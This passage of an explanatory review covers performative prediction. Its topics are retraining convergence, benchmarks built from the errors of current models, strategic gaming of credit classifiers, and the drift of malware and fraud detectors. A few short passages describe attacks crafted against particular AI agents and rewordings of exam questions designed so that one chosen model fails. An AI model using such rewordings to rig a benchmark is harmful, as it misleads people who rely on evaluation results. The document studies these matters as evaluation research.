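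This example adds memory to the reaction. When a curator keeps old items, memory instead replaces part of the reaction, because each old item takes the place of a new one. This matches another of Brown and colleagues' examples, where the new data are a mixture of the old data and a fresh response to the model.

### Carrying over half the items

Take the one-number benchmark, where new items have the correct answer s + b·f when the model answers f. Suppose half of each test comes from the previous test and half is new. The developer has fitted the model to the previous test, so the old items have an average answer of f. The next fitted answer is therefore

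½f + ½(s + b·f) = s/2 + f(1 + b)/2

Each round now multiplies the distance to the stable answer by (1 + b)/2 instead of b. With s = 10 and b = −1.2, the multiplier is −0.1, whereas without the old items it was −1.2 and the swings grew every round. If the developer starts from an answer of 0, which was correct on the first test, its next three answers are 5, 4.5 and 4.55.

| b | Multiplier, all items new | Multiplier, half kept | Stable answer |
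|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | −1.2 | −0.1 | 4.55 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 6.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | −20 |

The stable answers are the same as without carry-over, because old and new items are alike once the test and the model have stopped changing. But carry-over doesn't make the answers converge when b = 1.5. They go 5, 11.25, 19.06 and keep growing. If the curator keeps a share k of the items, the multiplier is k + (1 − k)b, which is above 1 whenever b is above 1, unless the curator keeps the whole test. But for b = −1.2, keeping just over 9% of the items is enough for convergence.

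Carry-over thus steadies a benchmark that moves away from the models' answers. If the reference answers drift towards the models' answers, carry-over only slows convergence. With b = 0.5, cutting the distance to the stable answer a hundredfold takes 17 rounds with carry-over and seven without it.

Brown and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the case with b = −1.2, even though retraining converges quickly. There κ is 0.6 and β equals γ, so the quantity in the theorem's condition is 1.2, which is too large. The condition is strict enough to guarantee convergence even when every change acts in the worst direction, but here the pull of the old items and the reaction to the model partly cancel.

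They also studied delayed retraining, in which the developer leaves a model in place until the data have settled and then refits. This would undo the benefit of carry-over, although it sounds safer. If the model keeps answering 0 in the example, the average correct answer goes from 0 to 5, 7.5 and 8.75, and approaches 10. A developer who waits for the average to settle at 10 before refitting has the original multiplier of −1.2 again.

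With the same numbers, an unchanged model gets a worse score every year. Its squared error, measured against the average correct answer, rises from 25 in the first year to 56 in the second and 77 in the third. Brown and colleagues therefore define the optimal model by its long-run loss, the loss after the data have fully adjusted to it. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe the set-up as a Markov decision process, the standard framework for reinforcement learning, with the current data as the state and the deployed model as the action. The developer has more information than a typical reinforcement learner, though, because it sees the data in each round as well as the score.

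### Slow reactions and old training data

Memory can also come from people who react late. In another of Brown and colleagues' examples, one group of loan applicants responds to the current model, a second group to the previous model and a third to the one before that. Retraining converges in this example under the memoryless condition, ε below γ/β, although κ is not below 1. Attackers may also respond at different times, if some read about a new spam filter months after others.

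They simulated the three groups with credit data on 18,357 people. Retraining every round converged in less time than retraining every third round, but needed more refits at weak and moderate reaction strengths. The models became accurate well before they stopped changing. In the first ten rounds at the moderate strength, the fastest group received about 2% more favourable predictions than the slowest under either schedule.

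When a benchmark reacts late or a developer trains on old data, the next model is the best fit to a mixture of responses to several past models. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* studies training on old data, with any weights on past rounds that add up to 1. The weights can change how fast retraining reaches a stable model, but not which models are stable.

The paper proves that the 2020 result cannot be improved for ordinary retraining, because on some problems the distance to the stable model shrinks only by a factor of εβ/γ per round. For the version of the theory that measures sensitivity by predictions, it redefines sensitivity so that the constant K drops out of the convergence factor, then proves a matching limit.

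If K is close to 1, fitting to the average of the last two rounds can work beyond this second limit, up to the factor of 1.155 mentioned earlier, because each change in the predictions is then at most 0.87 times the old factor times the larger of the two preceding changes. The guaranteed speedup is modest because this bound only ensures progress every second round. With a factor of 0.95, the changes shrink a hundredfold within 48 rounds, instead of 90 with ordinary retraining. With a factor of 0.5, ordinary retraining has the better guarantee, seven rounds instead of 12.

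Better weights could do more, but the paper proves that, under the 2020 assumptions, no weighting of past rounds can guarantee a factor below εβ/(2γ), half the ordinary one. If the ordinary factor is 0.9, reaching that limit would cut the rounds needed for a hundredfold reduction from 44 to six, though nobody has shown that any weighting achieves this.

In experiments with the earlier map of rejected bank customers, the researchers measured how much a model's loss shifted when the data changed in response to it. Training on two rounds instead of one nearly halved this shift, especially early on, and the advantage remained after 50 rounds. Including more rounds in training helped less and less, while the time and memory needed grew in proportion to the number included. This measure may somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because a model that changes slowly also causes small shifts, even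 when it's still far from stable.

In the one-number benchmark, the gain from fitting to the last two tests depends on b. With all items new, this method converges for every b between −2 and 1. With b = −1.2, the answers are 10, 4, 1.6, 6.64 and 5.06, and they slowly converge to about 4.55. With b = 0.5, the answers would converge faster if the developer used only the latest test.

### Change that no model caused

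The mixture in *Partially Performative Prediction* covers outside changes such as a new school syllabus. In symbols, the data in round t are

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ

where Pₜ is the outside part and αₜ is its weight.

Because both can change over time, each round has its own stable model, and a developer can't hope to converge to one model and stop. The paper instead measures how well the developer keeps up. Stability regret is the sum over all rounds of

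(performative risk of the deployed model) − (performative risk of that round's stable model)

A second version uses each round's optimal model for comparison. The first version, stability regret, can be negative because a stable model is not always a good one, so low stability regret does not guarantee a low loss.

Let q be (1 − α)εβ/γ, where α is the smallest weight that the outside part has in any round. If q is below 1, repeated retraining satisfies

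stability regret ≤ L′/(1 − q) × (starting distance + path length)

L′ is the most that performative risk can change per unit change in θ. The starting distance is the distance from the first model to the first stable model, and the path length is the total distance the stable model moves over all the rounds. If the stable model stops moving, the regret stays below a fixed limit however many rounds follow. When the stable model instead jumps every round, the developer is always fitting to outdated conditions.

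Outside change therefore has two opposite effects. It dilutes the reaction, so retraining can converge at a larger ε, but it also moves the target. In the one-number benchmark with b = 1.5, any constant outside share above one third makes retraining converge, which carrying over old items could not do. Suppose half the test is a permanent set of items with the answer 10. The fitted answer then stops running away, but it settles at 40 rather than 10, midway between the permanent items' answer and the other items' answer of 70.

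The direction of the feedback also determines how much an outside change moves the stable answer. If the outside part is a quarter of the test and its correct answer rises from 10 to 20, the stable answer rises from 5.3 to 6.6 when b = −1.2, and from 100 to 125 when b = 1.2. Positive feedback turns a small outside change into a large one, and someone who looked only at the benchmark's history could easily attribute the whole change to the models.

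The paper tests these effects on credit data from 30,000 people, with a simulated reaction to the model. When the outside part changed at random each round, regret was lower if that part's weight shrank quickly. When the outside part stayed the same, regret was lower if its weight shrank slowly, and lowest when there was no reaction to the model.

Gradient steps have a guarantee similar to that of full refits if the developer uses the whole distribution or collects more and more cases between releases. For a developer who releases a model after every single case, the known guarantee is weaker, and the paper leaves open whether it can be improved. Keeping up with the optimal model is harder. One method deploys two slightly different models in each round, for example to two halves of the population, to estimate how performative risk changes. An organiser could imitate this by running two versions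 of a benchmark in parallel, each changing in response to a different model. The method also requires performative risk to be convex.

### When several developers share the data

In *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022) let each developer's data depend on every developer's model. In one of their examples, navigation apps share one distribution because they all forecast the same travel times, which depend on the routes that all of them recommend. In another, universities select students who tailor their applications to several universities at once, and each university has its own distribution.

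Let θᵢ now be developer i's model and Dᵢ the distribution of that developer's data. The n models form a performatively stable equilibrium if, for every developer i,

θᵢ = the θ with the lowest R(θ, Dᵢ(θ₁, …, θₙ))

In a performatively stable equilibrium, no developer would change their model by refitting it to the current data. In a Nash equilibrium, no developer could lower their performative risk by switching models while the others keep theirs, even after the data have reacted to the switch. These equilibria correspond to stability and optimality for a single developer.

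The coin that follows the forecast shows how the stable forecast and the Nash equilibrium differ. With a single forecaster, the stable forecast was 75% and the optimal one 83.3%, because exaggerating made the coin easier to predict. If two forecasters share the same total influence equally, the stable forecast is still 75%, but in the Nash equilibrium both announce 78.6%, because each has only half the influence and so gains less by exaggerating. With ten forecasters, each announces 75.6%. If this carries over to benchmarks, a lab has less to gain from steering a test that reacts equally to many labs' models than one that reacts to its model alone.

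More developers can also make retraining less stable. Narang and colleagues proved that it converges to a unique stable equilibrium if

√(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²) < 1

where rᵢ is developer i's own factor εβ/γ, with ε measuring how far that developer's data can move when any of the models change. If all the factors are equal, each must be below 1/√n, which is 0.5 for four developers and 0.2 for 25. For example, suppose each of three navigation apps cuts the delay on a road by 0.4 minutes for every minute it adds to its forecast. One app alone would settle. Together they have b = −1.2, and if all three refit at the same time, their forecasts keep swinging. Each developer could test its own app, find a mild reaction and still end up in an unstable system. (The stable mixtures of the previous section exist for any number of developers, without this condition.)

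Narang and colleagues assume that all developers can see each other's parameters, which AI companies rarely allow. This matters little for plain retraining when each developer's loss depends only on its own model, because each developer can refit to its own data. To find a Nash equilibrium, developers must also learn how their data respond to their own models, for instance by adding random noise to what they deploy, and the guarantees need stronger conditions. Narang and colleagues left open the theoretical question of how either equilibrium compares with the best outcome for all developers together.

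Sampling noise makes such systems harder to interpret. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) shows how to calculate confidence intervals for the models that retraining produces. Errors from earlier rounds carry forward because each round's sample depends on the previous, imperfectly estimated models. An organiser who treats every round as an independent sample would therefore understate the uncertainty.

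Developers don't need to have equal influence on a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a bank that tightens its approval threshold, which sends more applicants to other banks. Those banks then see different applicants even though their own models haven't changed. Likewise, a curator who replaces the items that the leading model solves changes the test for every other lab, including labs whose models the curator has never looked at.

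Reference answers can put a smaller lab at a disadvantage in the same way. Suppose the people who write them use Lab A's model, and the reference answer is 10 + 0.5 × (A's answer). If A keeps refitting, its answer settles at 20, with no error. Lab B has no influence on the references and still answers 10, which was correct before anyone used a model, so its squared error is 100. B can remove the error by refitting to the new references, but then its score improves because it has copied A's answer of 20.

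## Test items chosen because current models fail them

Benchmark builders often include a question only if current models get it wrong. The test then depends on those models by design, and researchers have studied this dependence in actual benchmarks.

### How builders find the items

One method is to have people write questions until a model makes a mistake. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) used it for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage implies a second sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open. Annotators saw a passage and one of the three answers, then tried to write a sentence for which that answer was correct but the model would choose another. Other people checked the result. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers trained a model on the items collected so far, so annotators had to find new weaknesses.

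The other method starts from a finished pool of questions and removes the ones a model can easily answer. The AFLite algorithm uses that model to turn each question into a list of numbers, then trains many simple classifiers to answer the questions, each on a random part of this data. It discards every question that enough of the classifiers get right. It repeats the process with new classifiers on the remaining questions until a pass removes few of them.

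### Harder tests or different ones

Dynabench is an online platform where people write questions against a current model. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) argued that fixed benchmarks become saturated too quickly to guide research. GLUE, a set of language tests that its makers had thought too hard for existing methods, was saturated within a year, yet the top-scoring models still failed on simple examples. People who look for mistakes can find such weaknesses, and their success rate is a measure of the model. On Dynabench's first four tasks, 33% to 44% of the examples were model errors that other people had confirmed.

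The platform's hate speech project offers some evidence that this improves models. Trained analysts wrote statements to trick a classifier, and the researchers retrained it after each of four rounds. The analysts tricked it less and less often. The last classifier also scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and did better than the models HateCheck's creators had tried. HateCheck did not change between rounds, so a change in the test cannot explain that result.

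Hard items also have a statistical advantage. Bowman and Dahl (2021) point out in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that a few thousand items are enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 81%, while detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many.

Bowman and Dahl argue that collecting examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Skills that the model used to screen items has already mastered can disappear from the test, although the task still requires them. Developers also gain an incentive to build models that are different without being better. A new model can top the leaderboard by making fewer errors than the screening model, or just by making different errors that the test has no items to detect. A developer could aim for different errors by avoiding all the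 data that the screening model was trained on. Bowman and Dahl would rather make fixed tests harder, larger and more carefully labelled, with occasional competitions to see which of several systems is hardest to fool.

Kiela and colleagues anticipated some of this. They proposed scoring each model on the items from all rounds and on good fixed tests, so that a model loses points if it forgets an old skill. They also suggested screening items with several models of different designs, to make the items depend less on any one model. They asked how a benchmark could account for models that don't exist yet and answered, "Obviously, we can't", but they hoped that a varied group of good models would be close enough.

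### A small change of model, a large change of test

The convergence theorem for repeated retraining requires similar models to lead to similar data. Choosing test items because the current model fails them breaks this condition. Suppose models A and B are each 99% accurate and never err on the same case, so they disagree on 2% of cases. If the curator builds the next test entirely from the current model's errors, the test built after A shares no cases with the test built after B. Measured by the share of cases that differ, the distance between the models is 0.02 and the distance between their tests is 1, so the sensitivity ε is at least 50.

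It makes no difference if the models share some errors. If A and B have half their errors in common, they disagree on 1% of cases and half of each test differs, which gives 50 again. For two models with the same error rate e, the ratio is always

1 / (2e)

unless they fail on exactly the same cases. At 99.9% accuracy it is 500. The reaction therefore gets stronger as models improve, and no finite ε covers every pair of models. The version of the theorem for neural networks doesn't apply either, because each test contains cases that the other lacks.

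Keeping old items makes the jump smaller. If a share k of the test stays the same and the rest consists of the latest model's errors, the tests that follow A and B differ by 1 − k. With k = 0.9, the ratio drops from 50 to 5, but for any fixed k below 1 it grows without limit as the models' error rate falls. In the main design that Shirali and colleagues analysed, if the curator mixes all the parts equally, the newest errors make up half of the second test, a third of the third and a tenth of the tenth.

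Even a small share of new items can overturn a ranking. Suppose 90% of the test is old items, of which A fails 1%, and the other 10% is new items that A fails. A then gets 10.9% of the test wrong. A challenger that fails 12% of the old items, but none of the items A fails, gets 10.8% wrong and takes first place. Bowman and Dahl's worry thus applies even when the challenger makes twelve times as many errors on the original task. If the curator then targets the challenger, A can win back first place in the next round, and the lead can keep changing without any progress.

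### The bias against the screening model

Comparisons between models are also unfair within a single round. Suppose A and B each answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly and their errors are independent. A fails 200 questions, and B answers 160 of those correctly. On a test made of A's failures, A scores 0% and B scores 80%, although the two are equally good. If B instead shares half of A's errors, B scores 50%.

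Screening with both models doesn't solve the problem. If the test keeps only the 40 of the 1,000 questions that both A and B get wrong, they tie at 0%, while a third model with the same ability and independent errors scores 80%. The test still favours any new model whose mistakes differ from theirs. This advantage shrinks as all the models share more mistakes.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the bias on 18 language models of the time, with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They used AFLite to filter four English datasets with each model in turn, then scored all 18 on the remaining items. Stronger screening models produced harder tests. On one inference dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest screening model, none scored above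 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

When the screening model and the tested model shared a pretrained base, the tested model usually fell several places in the ranking, and it never rose. The relative ranking of two models also changed with the choice of screening model when neither had done the screening. Phang and colleagues give two possible explanations. Filtered tests may be unreliable for comparing models, or the remaining questions may be so hard that most models are close to guessing and small differences in luck change their order. Scores on the two inference datasets clustered between 35% and 45%, which fits the second explanation, but the leaderboard is hard to interpret under either one.

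Phang and colleagues had much less evidence about items that people had written against a model. RoBERTa-Large, the target in the second and third rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, scored markedly below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored about at chance. One would expect a score below chance if annotators had kept the questions that this model gets wrong. However, they tested only two models that had been targets for human writers, and they drew no firm conclusion. They advised evaluators not to judge a test's difficulty by the score of the model used to screen it.

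*Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025), a more recent study, found no such bias in its ranking of language models by how well they resist attacks when used in AI agents. Each of its 210 attacks was first made against a particular model. The overall ranking stayed the same when each model's score left out the attacks made against that model. This result may depend on the attacks having been made against many models, so that no single model's failures make up most of the test.

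The bias can also favour the screening models. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, keeps only the harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused to answer. Refusing counts as success here, so the selection could raise those families' scores. According to the paper, two warning signs would be that all five families outscore the other models, and that the one model version used in both screening and evaluation outscores its close relatives. Someone could also create the bias on purpose. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) looks for rewordings of exam questions that one chosen model gets wrong while two others still get right.

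### What further rounds achieve

Dynamic benchmarks are meant to improve models round after round, and Shirali and colleagues asked how far this improvement can go. In their model, the error rate of the developers' classifier on the current test is at most ε higher than that of the best available classifier. If a perfect classifier is available, ε is the highest error rate the developers' classifier can have on that test. If ε were also 0, no classifier would repeat an earlier one's mistake, and after three rounds a majority vote of the three classifiers would always be right.

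With a positive e, some mistakes recur, but few. Half of the second test consists of the first classifier's errors. The second classifier gets at most a share e of the whole test wrong, so it can repeat at most a share 2e of those errors. The first classifier's errors were at most a share e of all cases, so both classifiers fail on at most

2e × e = 2e²

of all cases. Working out the other two pairs in the same way gives a total of at most 11e² for the majority vote, provided that the first test is a fair sample of the target cases. With e = 1%, the vote is wrong on at most 0.11% of cases, about a ninth of what one classifier guarantees. Shirali and colleagues state the general result as an error of order e², plus a further term if the first test differs from the target.

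More rounds might reduce the constant in front of e², but they cannot guarantee an error of a smaller order. For any number of rounds and any way of weighting the items and the votes, there are provably problems on which the majority vote still errs on at least e²/8 of cases. This is because a benchmark that accumulates errors cannot preserve everything that earlier classifiers got right.

This is a worst case, so Shirali and colleagues also simulated the process on CIFAR-10, a set of labelled pictures, and on SNLI, an inference dataset. They kept only the items that a first model had answered correctly, so zero error was possible. Over 100 runs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on SNLI, the majority vote's average error levelled off above zero. On CIFAR-10, runs that started badly tended to stay bad. The simulations reweighted existing items rather than having annotators write new ones.

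A more complicated design can achieve a lower error by running three benchmarks of three rounds each, where each new benchmark includes the errors of the previous majority votes. A vote among the three majority votes then has an error of order e³, and on some problems the error is at least e³/2. The nine rounds have to happen in sequence, so at one round a year they would take nine years.

Wrong or arbitrary labels cause a more serious problem. Suppose 2% of yes/no cases have random labels and e is 1%. Any classifier fails on half of the random cases, which is 1% of all cases, and it may fail on up to another 1% elsewhere, so at least half of its errors have random labels. If these errors make up half of the next test, the share of randomly labelled items rises from 2% to at least 26% in a single round. Shirali and colleagues proved that random cases take up a substantial part of the test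 whenever their share of the population exceeds e, at least for a number of rounds that depends on the ratio of that share to e.

Phang and colleagues found a similar drift in real data, in the two datasets that had five annotators per item. Stronger screening models left items on which the annotators agreed less. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these items were mislabelled, ambiguous or just hard. Having other people check the items, as Dynabench does, should remove careless mistakes, but it can't settle a real disagreement about what a sentence means. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that 20% of the examples across several inference datasets were significantly ambiguous, which is far higher than a good model's error rate. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more judgements on such items and scoring models on how well they predict the spread of human answers.

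All these results measure success on a fixed target distribution, which serves as an anchor. Performative risk would give a different picture. If the curator keeps a share k of a representative test and fills the rest with the model's own errors, a model with error rate e has a performative risk of

k·e + (1 − k)

because it fails every new item by construction. With k = 0.9, A's risk is 0.109 and the challenger's is 0.208. Performative risk therefore ranks the two correctly, although the challenger beats A on the test that A brought about. But it stays above 0.1 as long as the model makes any errors at all. On the fixed target, A's error rate could fall from 1% to 0.1%, a tenfold improvement, while its performative risk only fell from 0.109 to 0.101.

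### Two current exams

For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti and colleagues collected difficult academic questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, with a prize pool of $500,000. Several leading models tried each question first. A short-answer question went to human review only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that stumped the models, and expert review reduced these to 2,500.

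The first published scores ran from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, which answered only the questions without images. Phan and colleagues call the low scores "partially by design". The models used for screening would have scored 0% if they always gave the same answer to the same question. But a model that gets a question right one time in five will fail a single attempt 80% of the time and may still get it right later. Phan and colleagues therefore warned against treating small changes in scores near zero as progress. Models that were not used for screening also did poorly. Most of the questions must therefore have been hard for the models of early 2025, so the 80% example, which treats errors as independent, describes this exam poorly.

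By November 2026 the best scores were far higher. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. Luck in the first screening can't explain a rise this large, though tools may account for some of it. The exam's makers have also released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, according to *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*, by the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

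*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) selects easy questions that models get wrong, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. In May and June 2026, researchers at Google ran each candidate question four times on each of five models (two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI). To qualify, a question had to be simple and familiar, at least one model had to answer it wrong at least once, and the failure had to look absurd. The finished exam has 544 questions in families of four close variants.

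This screen is much weaker than the one for *Humanity's Last Exam*. If all five models answered a question correctly 98% of the time, with independent mistakes, the chance of at least one error in the 20 attempts would be

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

so many questions that models nearly always answer correctly could qualify. This helps to explain why the best scores on one exam started near 0% and those on the other near 100%, although the builders of both used model failures to choose the questions. The five best of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%.

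That figure doesn't measure how reliable these models are on easy questions in general, because the exam excluded questions that all five screening models answered correctly four times out of four. Including those questions would presumably raise it. The screening may also affect comparisons between companies. Google and Anthropic each had two models on the panel and OpenAI had one, so if new models inherit the weaknesses of their predecessors, the questions may be slightly harder for Google's and Anthropic's models.

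Google launched the exam with a three-week public contest that offers $50,000 for tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). If a later version includes the winning tasks, the models that contestants used to find them will be at a disadvantage, so the ranking on that version may depend partly on which models they used.

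## Attackers who adapt to the system being tested

Attackers look for model failures, as curators do, but for profit rather than to make the test harder. They stop when the effort or expense of producing a failure exceeds the gain. Strategic classification, the standard model of gaming, derives a distribution map from this calculation.

### How people respond to a classifier

Take a bank that multiplies an applicant's features by weights, adds up the results, and treats a high total as a sign of likely default. With one feature x and weight θ, an applicant who changes x to x′ gets a total of θx′. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the applicant's gain falls in proportion to this total and that the cost of a change grows with its square. The applicant therefore picks the x′ that maximises

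−θx′ − (x′ − x)²/(2ε)

The slope of this expression is −θ − (x′ − x)/ε, which is zero at

x′ = x − εθ

If θ = 0.5 and ε = 2, the applicant lowers the feature by 1, for a gain of 0.5 and a cost of 0.25. If every change cost half as much, ε would be 4 and the applicant would lower the feature by 2.

This ε is also the sensitivity of the distribution map. When the bank replaces θ with θ′, each applicant moves from x − εθ to x − εθ′, a distance of ε|θ − θ′|, so the whole distribution moves by at most that distance. Sensitivity is higher when features are easier to change. With several features, each one that applicants can change moves by ε times its own weight.

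The assumption of a steady gain matters because it doesn't hold for someone who only needs a pass. That person has no reason to change anything once approved, and gives up if the cut-off is too far away, like the spammer who would have to change six words.

In this model everyone moves by the same amount, which doesn't necessarily hurt the bank. All the totals fall equally, so the ranking of applicants stays the same, and the bank can correct the totals by adding a constant. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) point out in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* that prediction doesn't suffer if everybody is equally good at gaming, and can even improve if the people who find gaming easy are the ones the decision-maker wants to select.

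### Committing first, or reacting each time

The bank deploys its classifier first and the applicants respond, which economists call a Stackelberg game. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader makes its best choice given how the followers will respond. For the bank, this choice is the classifier with the lowest R(θ, D(θ)), which is the performatively optimal one. A bank that keeps retraining takes the applicants' latest features as given each time, so it can only aim for stability.

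An invented example shows the difference. A lender sets credit limits from one feature of how people use their phones. Before anyone games the feature, it equals the right limit for each borrower and has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The lender sets each limit at a constant plus w times the feature. Half of the borrowers can't change the feature, and the other half raise it by 2w.

The lender starts with w = 1, which fits the old data perfectly. Half of the borrowers then get a limit that is too high by 2, so the average squared error is 2. If the lender keeps refitting, the weight moves to 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and settles at about 0.68 with an error of 0.32. A lender who anticipates the response chooses w = 0.59 and gets an error of 0.29. The lower weight gives people less reason to game the feature, a benefit that refitting does not account for.

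If the convergence condition from the 2020 theorem holds, retraining can't end up much worse than the Stackelberg solution when ε is small. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the difference in performative risk is at most

2Lε(L_θ + Lε)/γ

where L and L_θ are the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the case and in the parameters. This was the first guarantee for retraining against strategic responses.

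Finding the Stackelberg solution directly is often difficult. Hardt and co-authors showed in 2016 that finding even a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no fast method for the general problem. They did find a fast method for certain cost functions.

### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues used credit records from Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, to test retraining. The records covered 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted, and included ten features, each scaled to a variance of 1. Simulated applicants could change three of these: how much of their available credit they were using, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real-estate loans they had. Each time the model was retrained, applicants changed these features from their original values, x, to x − εθ, where θ is the model's weights on those features and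 ε sets how strongly applicants respond. The simulation assumed that these changes never affected whether a person defaulted, although in real life someone who pays off debts may become a safer borrower.

The bank used logistic regression, a standard method for yes/no predictions, with a penalty on large weights. This gave γ = 1000/18,357, or about 0.054. Since β was at least 2, the theorem guaranteed convergence only for ε below about 0.027. The main experiment used ε values of 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000, and only 0.01 met this condition.

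Full refitting settled within a few rounds when ε was small but did not settle when ε was large. In a version with only two features, both changeable, retraining converged close to the performative optimum at ε = 25 but alternated between models at ε = 100. The theorem's limit was therefore very conservative for this problem. Strong reactions also reduced accuracy only slightly, and it stayed close to 70% over about 30 rounds at ε = 80.

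The failures at high ε partly reflect how the bank fits its model. The loss that Perdomo and colleagues report penalises every parameter. If the bank could add an unpenalised constant to everyone's total, one refit would offset the shift and the other weights would never change, whatever the value of ε. This fails if some applicants can change their features more easily than others, as is true of real people.

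### A measured response

The simulation uses real data on borrowers but assumes how they react. Björkegren and colleagues measured real reactions in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, described most fully in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025). Their smartphone app recorded how people used their phones and paid them rewards, to imitate lenders who use such data to set credit limits.

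The researchers first paid randomly chosen participants to change a single behaviour, such as the number of calls they made, and measured how much it changed. Text messages were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing communication was easier than incoming. People who described themselves as tech-savvy found manipulation easier. The researchers then used these estimates to fit a rule that accounts for how people will respond.

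The researchers then offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed that they were, for instance, high earners. Telling people how a standard rule worked reduced its performance by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). Disclosing the rule that anticipated people's responses reduced its performance by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points).

The experiment comes closer to measuring a distribution map than simulations do. However, participants were openly invited to game the rules, and the predictions for untested rules assume that behaviour shifts in proportion to the weights.

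The experiment did not include repeated retraining, but the 2020 paper simulated it with numbers chosen to show how standard methods can fail. Each retraining used the data from all earlier rounds.

| Rule | Squared loss before people respond | Squared loss after they respond |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| After 1 refit | 3.3 | 626 |
| After 3 refits | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| After 100 refits | 8.4 | 2.1 |
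| After 1,000 refits | 9.2 | 1.96 |
| Rule that anticipates responses | 9.2 | 1.94 |

On the old data, the rule that anticipates responses had 34 times the loss of the standard rule, but once people responded, its loss was about 2,000 times lower. When the decision-maker refitted only to the latest round, the rules alternated and never settled. Rough estimates of people's costs were still useful. A rule based on double the true costs, which also ignored how one change affects the cost of another, had a loss of 10.8, which two refits reduced to 2.5.

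### How quickly malware and fraud detectors go out of date

Malware detectors lose accuracy as the programs they examine change. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected about a million Android apps dating from 2013 to 2025 for *LAMDA*, a benchmark for studying this decline. They trained four common types of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on later ones. The table gives the results for the detector that did best on apps from the training years. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

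| Apps from | F1 | Malware missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14, months kept out of training | 97.5 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–17 | 59.5 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–25 | 47.2 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

These are averages, and the results varied a lot between years. Other studies have found different rates of decline. In *Moirae* (2026), an Android detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92% accuracy in 2017 to 62% in 2021. But in *AsmRAG* (2026), the F1 of EMBER, a widely used detector, fell only from 94.8 to 90.5 over about 18 months.

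None of this decline can be a reaction to the detectors in *LAMDA*. The researchers trained them on archived apps years later, so no malware author in 2016 had faced them. In the theory's terms, these figures measure outside change. Some of that change may still come from malware authors who were evading similar detectors at the time. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools, which lets them learn directly what those tools catch.

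Haque and colleagues name attackers' adaptation as the most important cause of such change, alongside Android updates and changes in how developers write apps, but they don't measure each cause separately. Evasion could explain why missed malware rose while false alarms did not, but so could new kinds of malware that looked unfamiliar, if the detectors treated unfamiliar apps as harmless. The labels are also a problem, because an app counts as harmless if no antivirus program on the scanning service VirusTotal flags it. Malware that evades all of those programs is therefore mislabelled, and a detector that misses it loses no points.

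Keeping a detector up to date with outside change also does not make it resistant to attackers. *REPLICANT* (2026) found that the two problems were largely separate over three years of data. Updating detectors with newly labelled samples helped against the decline over time but did little against attackers who responded to the detector. Training against such attackers made detectors more resistant to them but did little to prevent the decline. A method that combined the two approaches did well on both problems.

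Companies that fight fraud assume that fraudsters will adapt. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026) describe *FraudFox*, a system in use at Amazon, and assume that fraudsters change their behaviour in response to its past decisions. The e-commerce system in *SHERLOCK* (2025) starts retraining when its main quality score, averaged over seven days, falls 5% below the level it reached after the last update. Retraining is sensible whatever caused the fall, but this trigger can't distinguish a change caused by fraudsters from a change in what honest customers buy.

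Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) write in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* that ordinary methods for detecting changes in data also cannot tell whether a model caused the change. They knew of no dataset in which anyone had detected a change caused by a model. In their experimental test, the operator temporarily gives some kinds of cases one prediction and other kinds the opposite, regardless of what the model would have predicted, then swaps them. If a kind of case becomes rarer whenever the operator blocks it and more common whenever the operator lets it through, the predictions are probably the cause.

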